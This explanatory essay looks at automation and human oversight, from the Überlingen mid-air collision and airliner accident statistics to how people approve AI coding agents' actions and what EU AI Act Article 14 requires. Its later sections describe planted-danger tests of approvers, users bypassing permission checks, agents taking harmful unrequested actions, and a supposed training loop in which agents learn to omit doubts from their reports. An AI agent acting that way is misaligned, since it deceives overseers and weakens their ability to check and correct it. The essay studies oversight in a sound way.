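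The controller in Zurich had given the order about a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. A second controller had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years, leaving the first to work at two screens while using a faulty telephone system to try to arrange a delayed Airbus's landing. Maintenance had also disabled the visual alert that would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to telephone Zurich eleven times without getting through.

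### Why the crew obeyed the controller

The controller's order to descend came first, and the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down when TCAS said "climb". The crew had seen the other aircraft on their display and expected to have to avoid it, so the controller's urgent order, which mentioned the traffic, seemed to settle what they should do. When the co-pilot objected, the instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated the order. Near the end, the co-pilot again mentioned the advice to climb, but he had no official role on the flight, and nobody responded.

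The crew could not have known that the controller was unaware of the TCAS advice. No system sent it to the ground automatically, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's radio message while dealing with the Airbus. The pilots also could not have judged the danger by eye, because the aircraft were closing at about 700 knots on a dark night. In those conditions, people can hardly judge another aircraft's distance or relative height until the last few seconds.

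The rules of the time gave the crew contradictory guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited maneuvers against TCAS advice, but it described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional tool. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement".

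Under Russia's rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same height was supposed to descend, and the Boeing was on the left. Those rules did not apply over Germany, and the investigators did not say that the rules influenced the crew, but they would have made descending seem more natural. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practiced in one, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted TCAS.

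The BFU listed the crew's descent against TCAS advice as an immediate cause of the accident, along with the controller's late order. It also blamed the unclear rules and the staffing in Zurich, and thought the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. This division of responsibility is fair, because the crew chose wrongly but had only a few seconds to decide whether to obey the controller or TCAS, which the authorities had left unsettled for years.

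### How the rules changed

Three months after the collision, the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS's advice, even if a controller gave a contrary order before, during or after it, unless following it was too dangerous. They argued that pilots should in principle keep the final say, but that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". ICAO now agrees that TCAS's advice takes priority over a controller's instructions, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

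A fixed rule matters more here than for most alarms, because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. Similarly, two drivers heading toward each other need to swerve in compatible directions, and if one driver decides alone, even a sensible choice can cause a crash.

The investigators also recommended sending TCAS advice to controllers automatically instead of relying on a busy crew to report it. Under the new rule, a controller who does not know about the advice may still contradict it.

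### Disuse

Disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped, often follows false alarms, but false alarms don't explain either of these accidents. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of the reactor, and the Tupolev's crew had another instruction that they thought carried more authority. More reliable emergency pumps or TCAS would not have changed either belief.

Disuse can also start with a company, as when Uber switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking in its test cars. The company may have good reasons, but it then needs something else to do what the disabled system did.

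Rejecting a machine's advice is not always disuse. The crew who abandoned their take-off at Denver because of a false stall warning would have done better to ignore it. People often cannot tell at the time whether the machine is right, so telling them to trust it more may only replace one mistake with another.

### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Individual accidents cannot show whether automation makes flying safer overall. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. It counts an accident as fatal if anyone dies or is seriously injured.

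| Generation | In service from | Main changes in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Flight computers that protect against dangerous maneuvers | 0.04 |

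The rate for the newest generation is about one-sixtieth of the rate for the oldest, but automation does not account for all of the difference. The figure for the first generation dates from around 1981, while those for the third and fourth are from 2025. Engines, weather forecasting, airports and air traffic control all improved between those years, and Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture.

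Comparing the third and fourth generations avoids much of this problem, because both are still flying. The third generation's rate is about three and a half times the fourth's. But older aircraft may fly different routes, carry more cargo or belong to airlines with less money for training and maintenance, so the groups differ in more than their computers.

The types of accident provide better evidence. Between the second and third generations of aircraft, the rate of crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 percent. Terrain warnings and better navigation displays address this danger. Between the third and fourth, the rate of accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91 percent, as we would expect if computers were keeping pilots within safe limits. General improvements in aviation probably contributed, but they don't explain as well why each type of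 accident fell when it did.

A terrain warning alerts the pilot to a danger and leaves the response to them, while a flight computer may block a command. The statistics therefore support using more automation, but they do not show that machines should always have final authority.

The manufacturer also has an interest in the result. Its A320 began the fourth generation, and its aircraft made 79 percent of that generation's flights in 2025. It puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, although the MAX entered service decades after the A320. At 2025 traffic levels, the third generation's rate would mean about 20 fatal accidents in ten years, so the two MAX crashes may account for about a tenth of that rate. Counting them in the fourth generation instead would narrow the gap between the two generations' rates but not close it.

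The statistics also leave out the Air India Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The 787 is a fourth-generation aircraft, and including the crash would raise that generation's average only slightly, to roughly 0.05. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body, does count the crash. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports that IATA recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 0.21 per million, compared with the manufacturer's 0.09 for the same year. The two organizations include different flights and accidents, so their figures are not directly comparable.

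Air France 447 and Asiana 214 were both flown with fourth-generation aircraft. An airliner can crash because its pilots do not understand its automation, even if that type of airliner has a very good safety record overall.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots fly fast and low, and they can lose consciousness in a hard turn. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, so engineers from the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed a system that takes control. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, then returns control to the pilot.

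The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and has since credited it with saving at least eight pilots. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. Cases like this are strong evidence that the system saves pilots, because the pilot could not have recovered alone. A conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later, so those cases are less certain.

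Pilots had reason to fear a system that could take over the controls during combat or low flying. Its designers therefore let pilots override it and made it intervene only at almost the last moment when it could still prevent a crash. The delay reduces unnecessary interventions, which might otherwise lead pilots to switch the system off.

### Who should have the last word

A designer can start by comparing the mistakes an override would prevent with those it would allow. As an invented example, suppose a safety system intervenes 1,000 times. People override it in 80 percent of the cases where it is wrong and 5 percent of the cases where it is right.

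| Interventions that are wrong | Mistakes if nobody can override | Mistakes if people can override |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 10 | About 52 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 200 | 80 |

With the more reliable system, people correct eight mistakes but wrongly reject about 50 good interventions, so perhaps they should not have an override. The same people, with the same judgement, should have one with the less reliable system, because there they prevent far more mistakes than they cause.

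The designer also has to weigh how much harm each mistake could cause. An unnecessary climb at cruising altitude usually does little harm, but ignoring a correct warning can kill everyone on board. The decision also depends on how much time people have and what they can see. An engineer with an hour, independent instruments and colleagues to consult may be able to judge whether a pump is faulty, but a pilot with half a minute and no reliable view of the other aircraft is a poor judge of whether TCAS is right.

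Reliability figures may also be wrong, particularly for a new system or one that depends on a single sensor. If designers cannot show that an automatic action will be right in unusual conditions, they should limit its force or duration and give people a practical way to stop it.

A design can limit when operators may override a machine without taking that power away. At Three Mile Island, a designer could have let operators reduce the emergency cooling only after instruments other than the pressurizer gauge showed that the water was well below its boiling point. Operators could still have slowed a pump that really was adding too much water. American regulators later required plants to install a meter showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. Three Mile Island already had the pressure and temperature readings needed to calculate this.

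## People who approve the actions of AI agents

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode pumps that were already running. Many AI agents let people step in earlier, because they ask for permission before they act. But nearly all of these requests are harmless, and the people who answer them are usually trying to get something else done.

### How an agent asks for permission

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can run other software. A chatbot can explain how to delete the files in a folder, but an agent can delete them itself. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, so most of the evidence about how people approve agents' actions comes from them.

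Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code and edits some files. Before it runs a command on the programmer's computer, it pauses and displays the command. The programmer can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about commands like this again. A long task can involve dozens of these pauses.

Checking the finished code does not replace checking the agent's commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose passwords, without leaving a trace in the code.

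In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in May and June 2026. Four of them relied at least partly on frequently asking the user for permission. The usual alternative was a second AI program that reviewed the agent's actions, but it gave users little insight into its decisions or control over them.

### One dangerous command per session

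Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers took part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

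The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed level.

Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but it explains only part of the result, because about 83 percent of the testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it. They may already have had a habit of clicking through requests, or may never have expected one to be dangerous.

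The testers also caught little that the checker missed. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the checker alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the checker caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the commands that got past the checker were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

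The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly three in four.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that automatic checking would become the default for several of its plans, and told customers that people who used it completed about 25 percent more code changes. The announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that the checker blocked in the experiment. That figure matters because a checker that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless.

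The company's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic checking. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

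### Requests and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if 99 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of all requests. But when the agent presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

People may read plans more closely because plans are in ordinary language and come up less often. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be clumsy or miss the point without being dangerous. The difference therefore shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

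Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic responded by letting the automatic checker make most of the decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and if the checker keeps blocking an agent, the program goes back to asking the user. This leaves people with the cases that the checker cannot settle, which is what worried Bainbridge. However, they may pay more attention to a request that comes once a day than to one that comes every minute. The experiment did not test this, because its participants saw every request.

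### What programmers say about their habits

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggested, though many admit to some carelessness. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent of the 107 believed they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

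About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to divide attention, but it only works if people notice which kind of request they have. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully evidently does not make people careful about approving its commands. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others the figure was 67 percent, too close to show a real difference.

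Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, a necessary check because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

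Developers in the survey who inspected "diffs", which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without checking closely. This may be because a diff gives a reviewer something specific to look at, or because careful people are more likely to open one. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of themselves, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

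Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review, and rules that users wrote beforehand. People can think about such rules once, while fresh, but the rules stopped the agent's overreach less often than either alternative. For most rules, people had chosen the option "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

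### Defects in work that looks finished

Users also have to decide whether to accept what an agent has produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study from October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short programming tasks each in Python. An agent wrote the code, and the programmers had to run a set of tests and get a pass before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed despite containing a defect, a silent failure. The researchers had told all the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

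The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

They had not simply skipped the checking. The table follows the 71 tasks through the steps that usually led to a fix.

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
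| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people checked the code only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

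These programmers checked, but often looked at the wrong thing, whereas a complacent pilot stops looking at the altimeter. A supervisor who counted their checks would have missed the problem. Time was a better sign, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they dealt with it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

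Beginners fixed about 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. An agent lets beginners produce code that they could not have written themselves and may not be able to judge.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that alertness fades quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This would fit the 1993 monitoring experiment, in which people kept checking a computer whose reliability rose and fell. But the second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. People also did about equally well on hidden defects before and after seeing a visible failure, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect.

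After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how their code had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the researchers were setting traps. People who approve agents' work in an ordinary job seldom get feedback this quickly.

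The experiment used small tasks with planted defects, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many defects programmers miss at work. The finding that confident people miss defects is more likely to apply there.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still supervise it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions with agents. New users of Claude Code used fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners.

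Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. That would be better than clicking through requests, because a person who follows the agent's progress for ten minutes may understand more than one who answers 20 questions about it.

Part of the increase in interruptions could come from how they are counted. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, which does not count as an interruption, but someone who has switched on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. The count would therefore rise as people switched to automatic approval, even if they watched just as closely. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and sometimes because the agent was slow or stuck. Experienced users still let more than 90 percent of the work steps proceed without interruption.

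Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more oversight. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. About 65 percent of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky command.

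This, together with the high rate of rejected plans, suggests that people are more useful when judging whether an agent is doing what they wanted than when inspecting its commands for danger. They know what they asked for, which an automatic checker can only infer.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem will grow, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code works if it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they would need to judge the agent's work, and newcomers may never acquire it.

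They also describe a feedback loop. AI companies may treat users' approval as evidence that an agent did well, and train later versions on it. Suppose tired users approve 80 percent of reports that mention the agent's doubts and 95 percent of equally good reports that leave them out. Training on those approvals will favor reports that omit doubts, so the next version's work will be easier to approve and harder to check, although nobody intended that.

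Like Bainbridge's paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research. Anthropic's experiment now directly supports its claim about fatigue, but a decline over 50 requests might disappear after a night's sleep. Lasting erosion is harder to establish. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between programmers' experience with agents and the number of hidden defects they fixed, though 36 people are too few to rule one out. A better test would measure the same programmers before they start using agents and again a year or two later. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the position paper does not demonstrate it in a real system.

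Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows a recommendation, so that they don't simply adopt its answer. It could finish a coherent piece of work and present all the changes together instead of making many small requests. It could also act freely within set limits and ask for explicit verification only before a step with serious consequences.

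Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. That would rule out most of the arrangements described so far, since a programmer who refuses a command delays their own project.

Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as airport security does with images of weapons. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error per tester, and 86 percent of the testers missed it. At that rate, an employer who retrained everyone who failed would have to retrain most of the staff. Planted errors may be more useful for finding out whether an approval step works at all than for deciding which reviewers to retrain.

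Some of these ideas conflict. Each question added to make people think is another prompt, so designers would have to remove several routine requests for every serious one they add. The paper concedes that tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down.

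Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They say clearer explanations would help but not solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and because explanations do nothing about long hours or unsuitable staff. They also doubt that better training will make agents safe enough to leave unsupervised, partly because the feedback for that training would come from worn-out people.

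Automatic checking is a more serious challenge to their position. They accept it for properties that need no judgement, but there is a strong case for wider use of a checker that catches 89 percent of dangerous commands. Money spent on improving the checker may prevent more harm than money spent on making reviewers more attentive. People would still have to decide what the checker should block and deal with actions that are harmless in general but wrong for the task.

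### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. Programming is not on that list, so the law would not cover most of the approvals in the studies above, but it could cover an agent that sorts job applications.

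The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires an AI system to let its overseers understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Stopping is not always safe, as Waymo's stalled robotaxis showed in San Francisco.

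Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak protection, since teaching people about these errors only partly worked in Skitka's experiment.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs gained so little from working together.

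Article 14 does not limit how many decisions a person may review in an hour or how long a shift may last. An overseer with a stop button, good training and full authority could still be reviewing the fifty-first harmless request in a row.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older European rule that restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 seems to call for a person to be involved in each decision. The paper argues that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, and that someone who monitors a system properly and can intervene may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without thought. This fits the evidence from programmers, provided the monitoring actually happens.

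Regulators will still need a way to tell whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to set clear standards for judging this, or for judging whether overseers recognize their own automation bias. It is easier for a company to document that it trained its staff than that they were paying attention.

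No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

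On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The same month, OpenAI said that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

### Ben Green's objection, and some replies

Rules like Article 14 may do harm if people cannot perform the checks the rules assume. Ben Green (2021) made this argument about government algorithms, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, after examining 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable to use and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility, much as blame can fall on the nearest human after an accident.

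A welfare office might buy a program that flags claims as fraudulent and require a clerk to confirm each flag. If the clerk confirms nearly all of them without checking them, the program is making the decisions. But the office can say that a person made them, and it may never have to prove that the program is accurate. Without the clerk, somebody would probably have asked for that proof before the office started using the program.

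Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the criticism seriously but read the evidence as mixed, citing cases where operators caught a machine's errors. In their view, oversight can reduce risk if the overseer can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, can control their own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly.

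The testers in Anthropic's experiment met some of these conditions. They had the power to refuse, and the dangerous command was on the screen in front of them, but they apparently lacked attention or a reason to care. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge, so a company could satisfy much of it and still have overseers with the same problem.

Sterz and colleagues also describe a way to give people a real choice. The machine produces a set of answers that very likely includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it without asking, and if it has several, a person picks one. This made decisions more accurate in some tasks. It is similar to asking a programmer which of two plans to follow, and people seem to answer that kind of question more thoughtfully than a request to click "yes".

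The text of Article 14 also partly answers Green. It treats human oversight as a protection against risks that remain after a system meets the law's other requirements, so a company cannot use an overseer to excuse a system that fails them. Whether regulators enforce it that way will only become clear after 2027.

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the law and would improve it. A regulator could require companies to plant errors in the work that overseers review and to report how many the overseers catch. If they caught 5 percent, the company could not count them as a safeguard. His claim that oversight rules make bad systems respectable is harder to test, because it concerns how agencies and the public behave, which experiments on approval do not measure.

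Dropping the requirement for a human overseer could also leave applicants with nobody to reverse the decision when a program wrongly refuses them a loan or a job. An overseer does not have to find such errors alone, because the applicants have every reason to point them out.
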